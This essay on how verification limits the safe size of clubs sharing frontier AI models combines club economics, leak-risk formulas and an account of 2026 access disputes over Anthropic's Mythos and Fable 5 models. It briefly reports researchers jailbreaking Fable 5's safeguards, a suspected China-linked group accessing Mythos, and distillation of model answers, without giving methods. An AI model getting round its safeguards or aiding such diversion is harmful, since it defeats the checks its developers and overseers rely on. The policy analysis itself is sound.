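# How Verification Limits the Size of Technology Clubs for Sensitive AI Research

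## What a technology club is and how its secrets escape

A technology club is a closed group of states or organisations that share a sensitive technology and keep it from outsiders. Governments have long pooled secret intelligence, and some now want to do the same with artificial intelligence. In June 2026, G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. A new member may bring a club researchers, money or a useful location, but it also adds a place from which secrets can leak. The number of members a club can safely have depends on how large that added risk is and how well the club can measure it.

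### Why a club has a best size

The idea that a club can be too small or too large comes from economics. Economists already had theories of purely private and purely public goods, and Buchanan (1965) wrote *An Economic Theory of Clubs* to close the gap between them. A purely private good, such as a pair of shoes, is best kept to one person or household. A purely public good serves any number of people without loss to anyone, so its ideal group of users has no upper limit. Most of the interesting cases lie in between, and for these the question is where to draw the "membership margin".

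Buchanan's method was to treat the number of sharers, n, as something that affects both a member's enjoyment of the good and the member's costs. At the best size,

uₙ / uᵣ = fₙ / fᵣ

The left side is the monetary value to an existing member of having one more person in the group. The right side is the change in that member's costs when one more person joins. Both are normally negative, because another swimmer makes a shared pool less pleasant but also lowers everyone's dues. Suppose a pool costs 1,000 a year and each extra swimmer reduces every existing member's comfort by an amount worth 30. Going from five members to six cuts each member's dues from 200 to about 167, and this saving of 33 outweighs the lost comfort. A seventh member would save each of them only 24, so the club should stop at six.

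Most of what an AI club shares does not get crowded as members join. A research result is just as useful to its first reader after nine others have read it, and a copied model runs as well as the original. Computing time and chips are exceptions, since two partners cannot both make full use of the same chip at once. If crowding were the only drawback of adding members, Buchanan's reasoning would favour admitting nearly everybody.

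Leakage, the passage of shared material to someone outside the club by deliberate transfer, negligence or theft, stops the club from doing so. It takes the place of crowding, which swimmers in a full pool can see and which ends when some of them leave. A leak, by contrast, may never happen, but if it does, the members may not notice, and expelling the member responsible does not undo it. The loss also falls on the whole club, while an applicant deciding whether to join has reason to count only its own share.

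The club therefore has to think in probabilities. The leak risk, p, is the probability that one member leaks in one year. The risk budget, R, is the highest probability the club will accept of at least one leak over a stated period. Each new member uses up some of the budget, and uses up more of it when p is higher.

### What members share and what they gain

The lightest form of sharing is model access, in which a partner sends questions to a model on someone else's computers and gets answers back, but never holds the model itself. The party that has physical possession of the computers, called the host, keeps a good deal of control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts its own model: monitor usage, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke access or discontinue the model. However, a partner can still use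 the answers to train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation.

Members may also share test results or test one another's models. American developers can again show unreleased models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them for dangers. Washington had asked them not to but reversed that request, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Test material can itself be sensitive. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives the example that a test of what a model understands about biological weapons may have to contain such knowledge.

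Sharing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, is a heavier commitment because whoever copies them can run the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership of allied states and companies that would train models on a shared computer cluster secure enough to withstand espionage by states. Keeping the weights there would be simplest, but members might want their own copies, and running a model in several countries can be faster and more efficient. The proposal therefore allows secure transfer of the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each participating country. It would also let licensed members receive advanced chips. The remaining thing a club might share is its training methods, the know-how about data, design and procedure that lets a developer produce the next model as well as run the present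 one.

A club does not have to offer all of this to every partner. An access tier is a level of membership defined by what a partner may see, run or hold.

The gains resemble those from sharing intelligence. The political scientist James Igoe Walsh studied these in *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*, using American dealings with Britain and West Germany in the early Cold War. States share to obtain what they could not otherwise get on acceptable terms. Even a report that only confirms what the recipient already believed has value, and so, presumably, do a second laboratory's tests of a model. The gains are largest when partners specialise and stop duplicating each other's work. But Walsh also saw that specialised partners depend on each other more, so the most valuable partners can also do the most damage. An AI club faces the same problem with a partner that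 has excellent researchers and plenty of chips, because that partner could contribute a great deal but could also make very good use of leaked material.

### Three routes out

Sometimes a member, or an official acting for private profit, deliberately leaks the material to an outsider. Walsh gives the example of a government that passes on a partner's intelligence to influence a third state's policy. A well-documented commercial case involves nuclear technology. In January 1984 Libyan officials met A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, who offered to sell them the technology for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Libya judged the project beyond its means. After more talks between 1989 and 1991 it bought design information, and in 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and components for another 200.

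By 2000 Libya was ordering thousands of centrifuges of a more advanced model. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), by the UN's nuclear inspectors at the IAEA, found that the centrifuge know-how came from one source, while intermediaries arranged the manufacture and shipping of equipment through entities in 13 countries. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* traces Khan's centrifuge to one designed by a European nuclear consortium, so the design had already been passed on once before it reached Libya. A club that worries only about its direct partners will miss this kind of onward transfer.

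Members can also cause leaks without meaning to. A member leaves a server badly configured, gives a contractor more access than the job requires, or sells surplus chips without asking where they will end up, and an outsider diverts the material. Joint work creates more opportunities for leaks. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) treats every participant with access to the shared model as a leakage risk in projects where several institutions train one model together. It also warns that when each site reviews its own security, the reviews vary in quality.

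The remaining route is theft, by outside hackers or by insiders working for someone else. Walsh notes that people with legitimate access may be under the control of a third state, so a government has to weigh the loyalty of individuals and political groups in the receiving country before it shares anything. Model weights are a valuable target. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and warns that a rival who stole the weights could erase years of technological advantage. It ranks protecting weights against the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security.

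The routes overlap in practice, since a thief often gets in through somebody's negligence. They are still worth distinguishing because different tools work against each one.

Secure enclaves mainly limit what a partner or a thief can copy. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer whose hardware keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator. Confidential computing means running programs inside enclaves so that data stays protected while in use. An attestation is a report, signed by the hardware, that lets a remote party check which code an enclave is running. Together, these let a host run a model for the club without being able to read its weights, as long as the hardware's protections aren't broken. If every member relies on the same design, however, the club risks a shared flaw. The probability that a single defect, such as a broken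 enclave design, exposes every member at once is called q. Enclaves also can't stop a visiting researcher who has understood a training method from taking that knowledge home.

Audits are the main tool against negligence. An audit here is an examination of a member's security by someone other than that member, before or after admission. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also counts internal reviews as audits, but a member's review of its own security gives the club little reassurance. Audits are weaker against deliberate transfer, because a government can secure its computers well and still choose to hand material over.

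The threat of losing access, money or cooperation on other matters can deter a member from passing material on and from spending too little on security. Such sanctions affect theft by a foreign spy agency only indirectly, by giving members a reason to guard against it, because the agency has no membership to lose.

### Being secure and being able to show it

The argument so far assumes that the club knows p, but usually the club has only an estimate, which can be badly wrong.

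Schneier (2008), in *The Feeling and Reality of Security*, observes that "security" means both a fact and a feeling, and that people can have either without the other. The two tend to match when people see enough good and bad outcomes to draw a conclusion and emotion does not distort their judgment. Schneier compares a new burglar alarm with a new national antiterrorism system. Crime rates will soon show whether the alarm works, but if there were no attacks before or after the antiterrorism system was introduced, nobody can tell what it achieved.

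Leakage looks much more like terrorism than burglary in this respect. Serious leaks are probably rare, and stealing a file by copying it leaves the original in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. That is mildly encouraging, but it could reflect either good defences or thefts that nobody detected or disclosed.

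As a result, the club excludes partners that have excellent security but cannot demonstrate it, losing whatever they would have contributed, and admits partners that have poor security but seem convincing. Reputation does little to distinguish them. Walsh points out that states keep their intelligence work so secret that partners struggle to find out whether anyone is keeping to the agreement, and that a state which accuses another of cheating may have to reveal what it shared. Official labels can be uninformative too. The American government runs a "trusted partner" programme for early access to AI models, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes widespread uncertainty about it.

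A club member may be secure without the others being confident of it, and verification is meant to close that gap. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, define the verifiability of an agreement as the extent to which the states involved can determine whether the others are complying. In a club, each member agrees to protect what it receives. A member may have honest reasons to resist inspection, since a full account of its defences would help anyone who wanted to break them. Sometimes nobody has suitable evidence to offer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that two wary parties would probably find it difficult to gain mutual confidence in existing chips. Even if such a chip were sound, the parties would still lack good grounds for relying on it.

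Verification limits a club's size because a club that cannot distinguish a partner with a low leak risk from one with a high leak risk has to treat them alike. It can admit both and run more risk than it intended, or refuse both and stay smaller than it needed to be. A member that improves its security lowers its true p, but the club can safely admit more members as a result only once it has reason to believe the improvement is real.

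### Why a leak cannot be called back

Arms control has its own verification problems, but a violation can often be reversed by destroying the equipment and, with it, the capability it provided. A technology club lacks that remedy. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build early warning radars only on the edges of their territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union built one deep inland, near Krasnoyarsk, because the permitted sites were remote and extremely cold. Michael Krepon recounts in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that correcting the violation meant, in practice, tearing down the radar. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded that the 30-storey station was "a clear violation". The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that demolition had begun by the following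 May.

Not every arms control violation is reversed. Russia deployed cruise missiles that broke the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces and did not give them up, and in 2019 Russia and the United States both moved to leave the treaty. Because missiles are physical objects, Russia could have destroyed them in front of inspectors, but it was unwilling to.

Even a cooperative state cannot prove that it has given up leaked information. Libya renounced its weapons programme in December 2003 and gave inspectors unrestricted access. The IAEA verified that no declared nuclear material had gone astray, but it could not give the same assurance about the designs. Much of the network's sensitive information, including material on nuclear weapon design, existed in electronic form, which made it easier to use and spread. A recipient can hand back a disc or delete a file in front of witnesses, but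 nobody can show that no other copy exists.

Leaked model weights are worse than leaked centrifuge drawings in one way, because the weights are already a finished product. A recipient with suitable chips can start using them almost at once. Libya bought its centrifuge design information around 1990 and, by its own account, did not complete a successful test of a single machine of that type until 2000, in large part because the machines were hard to make. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* says that once someone downloads the weights, the host loses all its controls over that copy, and the new holder can strip out the safeguards without the developer's knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise finds no reliable way to prevent existing copies from being used and shared.

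Both papers are about models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A leak to a single rival may do less harm, because the rival has its own reasons not to share what it gets and a stolen model loses value as better ones appear. But the rival then decides how far the material spreads. Punishing the member responsible may deter the next leak but can't undo this one, so a club has to do more of its checking before it shares than an arms control treaty requires. How much more depends on what it shares. The host can cut off model access in an afternoon, and someone might recover a diverted chip, which will eventually wear out anyway, but no one can take back weights or training methods once they have leaked.

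## Deciding what to share with which partners

A club should rank what it holds before it looks at any applicant, because a partner that is safe enough to use a model may not be safe enough to keep a copy of it. The ranking depends on how much harm a leak would do and on whether the club could withdraw the access afterwards. A rough way to combine the two is

D = h × T

Here D is the damage from one leak, h is the harm per month while an outsider can use the material, and T is the number of months the outsider can use it. The outsider can use the material until it is out of date or, if the club can withdraw access, until someone notices the leak and acts.

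In an example with invented numbers, an outsider who borrows a member's log-in does 2 units of harm a month, and the club notices after three months, so the total harm is 6 units. An outsider who copies the weights does 10 units a month, and the model stays useful for a year, so the total is 120 units. Monitoring that catches leaks within one month would cut the harm from the borrowed log-in to 2 units, but the harm from the stolen weights would still be 120.

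The same invented numbers help decide when a partner should get more access. Suppose its leak risk, p, is 2% a year whichever form of access it has. Letting it hold the weights instead of using the model remotely adds 2.28 units to the expected yearly loss (2% of 120, less 2% of 6). If the club would gain 1 unit a year from the change, it should refuse. If the partner could show its leak risk was 0.5%, the change would add 0.57 units to the expected loss, and the club should agree.

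Estimating h is harder than the arithmetic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, proposes criteria for how seriously to take a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Two of them also suit this problem well: how far the technique takes a user beyond widely available tools, and how many different harmful tasks it helps with. A club that applies them to its own assets may find that some closely guarded items would give an outsider very little. The answers also change quickly. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, dated 2 June 2026, predicted that many other developers would match the company's restricted Mythos models within 6 to 12 months, so a ranking made in June could be out of date by December.

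### Five access tiers

The table sorts the main assets into five access tiers, roughly from the easiest to withdraw to the hardest.

| Access tier | What a leaking member could pass on | What the club could still revoke |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over a network | Answers, log-ins, and material for training an imitation | All further use |
| Supervised testing before release | Test results and ways round the safeguards | Further testing |
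| Weights run only inside an enclave | Answers, and the weights too if the enclave fails | The keys that start the model |
| Weights held on the partner's premises | The whole model, with its safeguards removed | Updates and later models |
| Training methods known to the partner's staff | The ability to build similar models | Later discoveries |

Even at the lightest tier, the answers themselves can be dangerous. Mythos is unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic reported that about 50 organisations used an early version to find more than 10,000 serious ones in about two months. A dishonest partner could pass a batch of such findings to a spy agency before anyone closed its account, and closing the account would not undo the leak.

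The host can reduce this risk without expelling anyone by adding safeguards to the model. Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. The news site VKTR reports that Fable 5 reroutes some requests that look like distillation to a weaker model. The host can also put the model inside a product with a narrower purpose. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the company did this in August, when it made Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, a tool that scans code and suggests repairs. A partner that only wants to repair its software gives up little by using the tool instead of the model itself.

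The company hosting a model may not be its developer. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for American government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). Because the model runs on Amazon's computers, a club with this arrangement has to consider Amazon's security as well as that of the agencies receiving the answers.

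Supervised testing gives a few specialists access to a model before ordinary users, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Their knowledge of its weak points would help an attacker, but the developer can make some of that knowledge useless. After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic announced the filter less than three weeks after the dispute began, and admitted that it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

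If a partner runs the weights inside an enclave, the club can cut off access by withholding the decryption key the next time the machine starts, unless the partner has already broken the enclave and copied the weights. If the partner holds the weights on its own premises without an enclave, the club can only withhold updates and later models. That threat is serious while models become outdated within months, but it would weaken if progress slowed.

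If a researcher who knows the training methods changes jobs, no log records what they tell the new employer. That employer still needs chips, data and time to use the methods, so the harm starts slowly, but the methods may be useful for several generations of models.

Once the club has ranked its assets, it should offer each partner the lightest tier of access that delivers most of the benefit. A water company that wants to repair its software needs only a model's answers, and a government laboratory that checks models for dangers needs early access for its testers. A partner has a strong case for its own copy of a model only if the partner must keep working when the connection fails, as an armed force might.

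### Granting Mythos to partners abroad

The main access disputes of 2026 concerned use over a network and testing before release. They began with Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shares Mythos with organisations that maintain important software. On 2 June the company announced it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which relays a TechCrunch report based on the Financial Times, lists Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among the countries and describes them all as friendly to the United States.

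Anthropic chose the organisations based on how much they and the public stood to gain. It said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. A club should check security before giving access, but Anthropic did not set out the requirements in its announcement, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding they were.

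The White House soon asked Anthropic to revoke the access of one newcomer, SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, over alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom had seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024. The concern was about its parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have extensive interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. SK Telecom denied any connection with China, 서 (2026) reported in *앤트로픽 AI 수출통제에 韓 통신사 의혹…통신3사 "연관 없다"* for the Korean news site iNews24.

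Revocation worked in this case, since Anthropic removed one partner and left the others alone. It is harder to say whether SK Telecom deserved to be removed. Ownership is relevant to the risk of deliberate transfer because a parent company can put pressure on a subsidiary. But it is poor evidence of how well the subsidiary guards its log-ins, and the reported complaint did not address log-in security.

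Before the wider dispute broke out, the administration had also reviewed a list from Anthropic of 111 organisations with early access, according to a Washington Post report that Kim (2026) relays in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*.

### The June order

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to stop every foreign national from using them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that day.

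Americans lost access under an order that did not apply to them because the company couldn't tell who was foreign. The order took effect at once, and the company had, according to Anthropic, "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A club can prepare for this by recording, at admission, any attribute it might later need to use to exclude someone.

The government's reasons for the order are less clear than the order itself. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in the Miami Herald, 2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics and said it understood the government to be worried about a jailbreak. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked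 to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos.

These accounts are compatible, but they call for different remedies. A jailbreak is a defect in the model's safeguards, which the developer can try to repair without learning anything about its partners. If a partner is passing access to Chinese intelligence, the host needs to find and remove that partner, and a better filter on Fable 5 does little to help. Restricting access by nationality is a crude substitute for either remedy, since it shut out a British engineer at Anthropic's own office and did nothing about an American customer with careless security.

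The evidence about the jailbreak also seems too weak to justify so broad an order. Anthropic says several less capable models found the same software flaws that the Amazon researchers reported Fable 5 finding. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position, and researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre later agreed that Anthropic's safeguards were extremely strong. If the government had better evidence about China, it did not publish it. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress asked for the factual basis of the finding about military intelligence.

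Export law may give a government firmer authority over the transfer of weights than over the lighter tiers, where the 2026 disputes took place. Export control experts told Reuters that companies generally provide AI models by remote access, which the export regulations do not cover. A club should therefore write its power to cut off remote users into the membership agreement and not assume that export law, with its criminal and civil penalties, will provide it.

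The order also had a drawback that D = h × T leaves out. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) describes it as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The order strengthened calls abroad for "sovereign AI", meaning models and infrastructure that a country controls itself. Being able to withdraw access in an evening makes sharing safer for the host, but it also makes the access less valuable to the partner. A partner that expects sudden withdrawal has reason to put its money and researchers into an alternative, and a club that wanted those researchers then gains less from admitting the partner.

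### The "trusted partners" plan and the July restoration

Three days after the order, American allies took up the matter at the G7 summit in Evian-les-Bains. They discussed the "trusted partners" plan mainly with Lutnick, and one diplomatic source said the partners could be countries or companies, according to The Jerusalem Post.

A club should decide early whether its members will be companies or countries. If it admits a company, it can check one organisation's staff, owners and computers. If it admits a country, it has one new member on paper but depends on that country's government to vet every ministry, bank and laboratory that gets access. A country with fifty such organisations may have a much higher p than any one of them.

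Washington began by giving access to American organisations. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions that he called "certain trusted partners", including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved.

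The permission extended to the listed institutions' foreign employees. In two weeks, the government had moved from judging users by nationality to judging them by employer. A French engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5, while an equally careful engineer at a company in Paris had to wait. One argument for this is that the employer can supervise its staff and American courts have jurisdiction over the employer. That supports the policy on grounds of legal control, but it doesn't show whose computers are better protected.

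Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This comes closest to a security assessment of the partners, but he did not explain how the department had measured the risks. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time". A club should keep that power for emergencies, but it would be better to publish the grounds for using it, so that members know what conduct will get them removed.

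On 30 June the government lifted the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* attributes the decision to security commitments by Anthropic, which promised the US government earlier access to important new models, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments strengthened supervision of the developer but did not require a partner abroad to prove anything about its own defences.

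Access to Mythos 5 was restored more slowly. At the end of June, only the approved American organisations had it, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its other domestic and foreign partners. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that by early July Washington had gone back and forth between export controls and giving allies wider access through Glasswing, which frustrated European governments. At first, only a few countries, including Britain, could run their own evaluations of Mythos.

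Access to one model also did not guarantee access to the next. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it again limited the model to a set of American organisations while it discussed a broader release with the government. This makes membership look more like a series of separate applications to partners, but it is a useful way for the club to limit exposure, provided that it tells partners beforehand that each new model will need a new decision.

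### Holding models back from Britain's testers

In September the dispute moved to testing before release. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico account cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

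A senior American official told Politico that the reason was "Because they're American companies", and that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. Wanting a head start makes some sense, because if a new model can find thousands of flaws, the country that repairs its software first is safer during the weeks before others repair theirs. But this reasoning would apply equally to a partner with perfect security, so it isn't evidence that the British institute was likely to leak.

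The available evidence about the institute points the other way. It has tested leading models since it was founded in 2023, and Anthropic says it was among the organisations that worked with the company to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch. The American official did not accuse it of mishandling anything. A club that turns away a tester with this record also loses a second opinion on its models, which is one of the easier benefits to get from sharing.

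The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, less than three weeks after the request became public. In the Reuters version carried by The Straits Times, representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to requests for comment. The report linked the change to a softer American stance on international AI safety work. It mentioned no new finding about the institute's security, which had presumably changed little in those weeks.

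### What the decisions turned on

None of these decisions can be shown to have depended on a measurement of a partner's security. Anthropic's entry requirements for Glasswing came closest, because they concerned the partners' own defences, but the company has not reported how any applicant scored. The government's decisions followed nationality, ownership, the quality of the model's safeguards, and Washington's relations with Anthropic or with its own allies. Officials may have had classified assessments that supported the same decisions, but a partner can't respond to an assessment it never sees, and other members can't learn from it.

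Nationality deserves some weight even in a careful club, because a foreign government can order its citizens or companies to hand material over, and a host's courts may be unable to punish them afterwards. This justifies a higher estimate of p for deliberate transfer, but not for negligence or for theft by a third country's hackers. A well-defended foreign partner may be less prone to both of these than a badly defended domestic one.

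The American criteria were also hard to find out. The Information described the "trusted partner" programme as perhaps one of the most sought-after memberships in corporate America, despite confusion about how it works. By 1 August, government officials had also finished a framework for reviewing powerful models before release, but they showed it only to selected companies, leaving out most smaller and open-source developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenched the largest developers.

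A club has some reason for secrecy, because attackers can use a public list of partners to decide where to look and a detailed account of the checks to learn what to avoid. But it can publish the standard while keeping the list and the individual results private. If it keeps the standard secret as well, applicants cannot know which improvements would get them admitted, and a capable partner may stay insecure because it doesn't know what to aim for. Keeping the standard secret also makes it harder for anyone to notice when the club has overridden its own rules for political reasons.

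### What Britain and Canada share

On 13 October, two days after the Telegraph's report, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security first announced in 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) commits them to regular exchanges on the capabilities and risks of advanced models and on methods for evaluating them. They will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations between their AI institutes, and work on common security standards. The announcement does not provide for sharing model weights.

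Most leaks of findings and test methods would do less harm than leaks from any of the five tiers. Findings and test methods are no easier to take back than training methods, but an outsider who learns how a British team measures hacking ability gains much less than one who learns how to train a model with that ability. A club needs both h and T because material that it can never take back may still be safe to share if a leak would do little harm.

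Some findings are more sensitive, such as a working jailbreak or the details of an unreleased model. The two governments intend to report these through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already has clearances and handling rules. A new club with members outside such an alliance would have to set up equivalent clearances and rules before it could share the same reports.

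The arrangement also depends on the United States, which is not part of it. The models at the centre of the 2026 disputes belong to American companies, and the British institute tests them by voluntary agreement. If the US government asks those companies to withhold a model from Britain, Britain has less to share with Canada. Companies that do share a model have to consider that some of what the testers learn may reach Canada, and should agree beforehand which findings the institute may pass on.

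## Estimating how many members the club can hold

A partner that looks safe enough on its own may still be one too many, because the whole club suffers if any member leaks. Suppose that every member has the same leak risk, p, and that a leak at one member makes a leak at another no more or less likely. One member gets through one year without leaking with probability 1 − p. If n members must keep a secret for T years, this has to happen n × T times, so the chance of at least one leak is

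1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

Setting this equal to the risk budget, R, and solving for n gives the largest club that stays within the budget:

n = ln(1 − R) / (T ln(1 − p)), rounded down

The table applies the formula to invented leak risks, with an equally invented risk budget of 10%.

| Leak risk of each member (p) | Members if the secret must last six months | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
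| 2% | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 42 | 21 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 210 | 105 | 21 |

When the risks are this small, n is roughly R / (pT), so halving p about doubles the club's maximum size. With p at 0.5% and a one-year secret, a club of 21 has a leak risk just under 10%, and a 22nd member would raise it to 10.4%.

The club would find it hard to tell from experience which row a partner belongs in. A partner with an annual leak risk of 2% has an 82% chance of going ten years without a leak, compared with 95% for a partner with a risk of 0.5%. Ten years without a leak is therefore likely in either case, even though the club could hold four times as many of the safer partners.

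### How long the secret has to last

T is how long the club needs to keep the secret, and it matters as much as p. At a leak risk of 0.5%, a club that must keep a secret for five years can have 4 members instead of 21, because each member has five years in which to leak it.

Fast progress in AI shortens this time, since a stolen model is worth little once outsiders can get an equally good one legally. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough measure of how soon that happens. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two of them on hacking tasks, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that they performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. One of the two models, GLM-5.2, was released in June and was also tested by CAISI, the US Commerce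 Department's testing centre. CAISI found that it matched a closed model from February on hacking and one from the previous December overall.

Other estimates of the lag range from four to ten months. The research group Epoch AI put the average across all capabilities at four months for the first part of 2026, while a later entry in its *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months for hacking as of October. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. If developers tune their models to the public questions, the longer estimate is the better guide. With p at 0.5% and R at 10%, the club can hold 63 members if a secret lasts four months, but only 25 if it lasts ten.

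Even the longer figure may be too short for the club. The researchers count the lag from the day a closed model comes out, so a club that shares a model before release must add the months between sharing and release. AISI also warned that its results do not predict whether open models will soon match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Training methods stay useful longer than any one set of weights, so they need a much longer T.

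A club that keeps sharing new models also remains exposed to leaks. Suppose it replaces its model every six months and uses the table to admit 42 members, each with a leak risk of 0.5%. Each model has about a 10% chance of leaking while it matters, but over five years and ten models, the chance that at least one does is 65%. The club can accept this if it cares about each model separately, but it should not tell its members that the five-year risk is 10%.

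Progress can also raise p. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Members that were well defended last year may be less so when attackers have such tools, so the club would be wrong to shorten T in its calculation without also revising p.

### Adding a flaw that every member shares

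The calculation so far leaves out q, the risk of a shared flaw, taken here over the whole period of T years. The secret survives only if no such flaw exposes the club and no member leaks separately, so the chance of a leak becomes

1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^(nT)

With q at 5%, p at 0.5% and T at one year, the largest club within a 10% budget falls from 21 members to 10, because the shared flaw uses up about half the budget regardless of the club's size. If q is greater than R, no club size fits the budget, even if individual members improve their security.

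The club can also use the formula to decide what to repair first. In this example, halving q would raise the limit from 10 members to 15, while halving p would raise it to 21. If q were 9%, the limit would be 2 members. Halving p would raise it to 4, but halving q would raise it to 11. A club in that position should spend its money on the enclave design, or on using more than one design, before paying for another round of improvements at each member.

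### Weighing an entrant's benefit against its risk

A fixed risk budget takes no account of what a partner contributes. The obvious alternative is to admit each applicant whose benefit exceeds the expected loss it adds. If one leak does damage D, and the club already has n members, a new member adds an expected yearly loss of

D × p × (1 − p)^n

If a leak does 120 units of damage, the invented figure from the earlier example of stolen weights, and each member has a 2% risk of leaking and brings 1 unit of benefit a year, then the first member adds an expected loss of 2.4 units and the club should refuse it. The eleventh member would add 1.96 units of expected loss. The 45th would add only 0.99, slightly less than its benefit, so a club that already had 44 members should admit it. But with 44 members, the chance of a leak within the year is already 59%, and the expected loss is about 71 units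 against 44 units of benefit.

This perverse result comes from the factor (1 − p)^n. A newcomer's leak adds to the loss only if nobody else leaks, which happens less often as the others become more likely to leak. The calculation is correct if a second leak does no further harm, but in practice it might do considerable harm by reaching another rival, or by reaching the same rival months earlier.

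Buchanan's swimming pool club eventually stops admitting members because each extra swimmer saves the others less money than the one before. Here, the burden each entrant adds also falls. If the benefit stays at 1 unit per entrant, then once one applicant is worth admitting, every later applicant is too, and the club's size has no limit.

The club can avoid the trap by comparing clubs of different sizes instead of judging entrants one at a time. In the same example, any club of 1 to 105 members does worse than no club. At 106 members the total benefit starts to exceed the total expected loss, but the chance of a leak within the year is 88%. Anyone who accepts that risk has little need for a closed club and could consider publishing the material.

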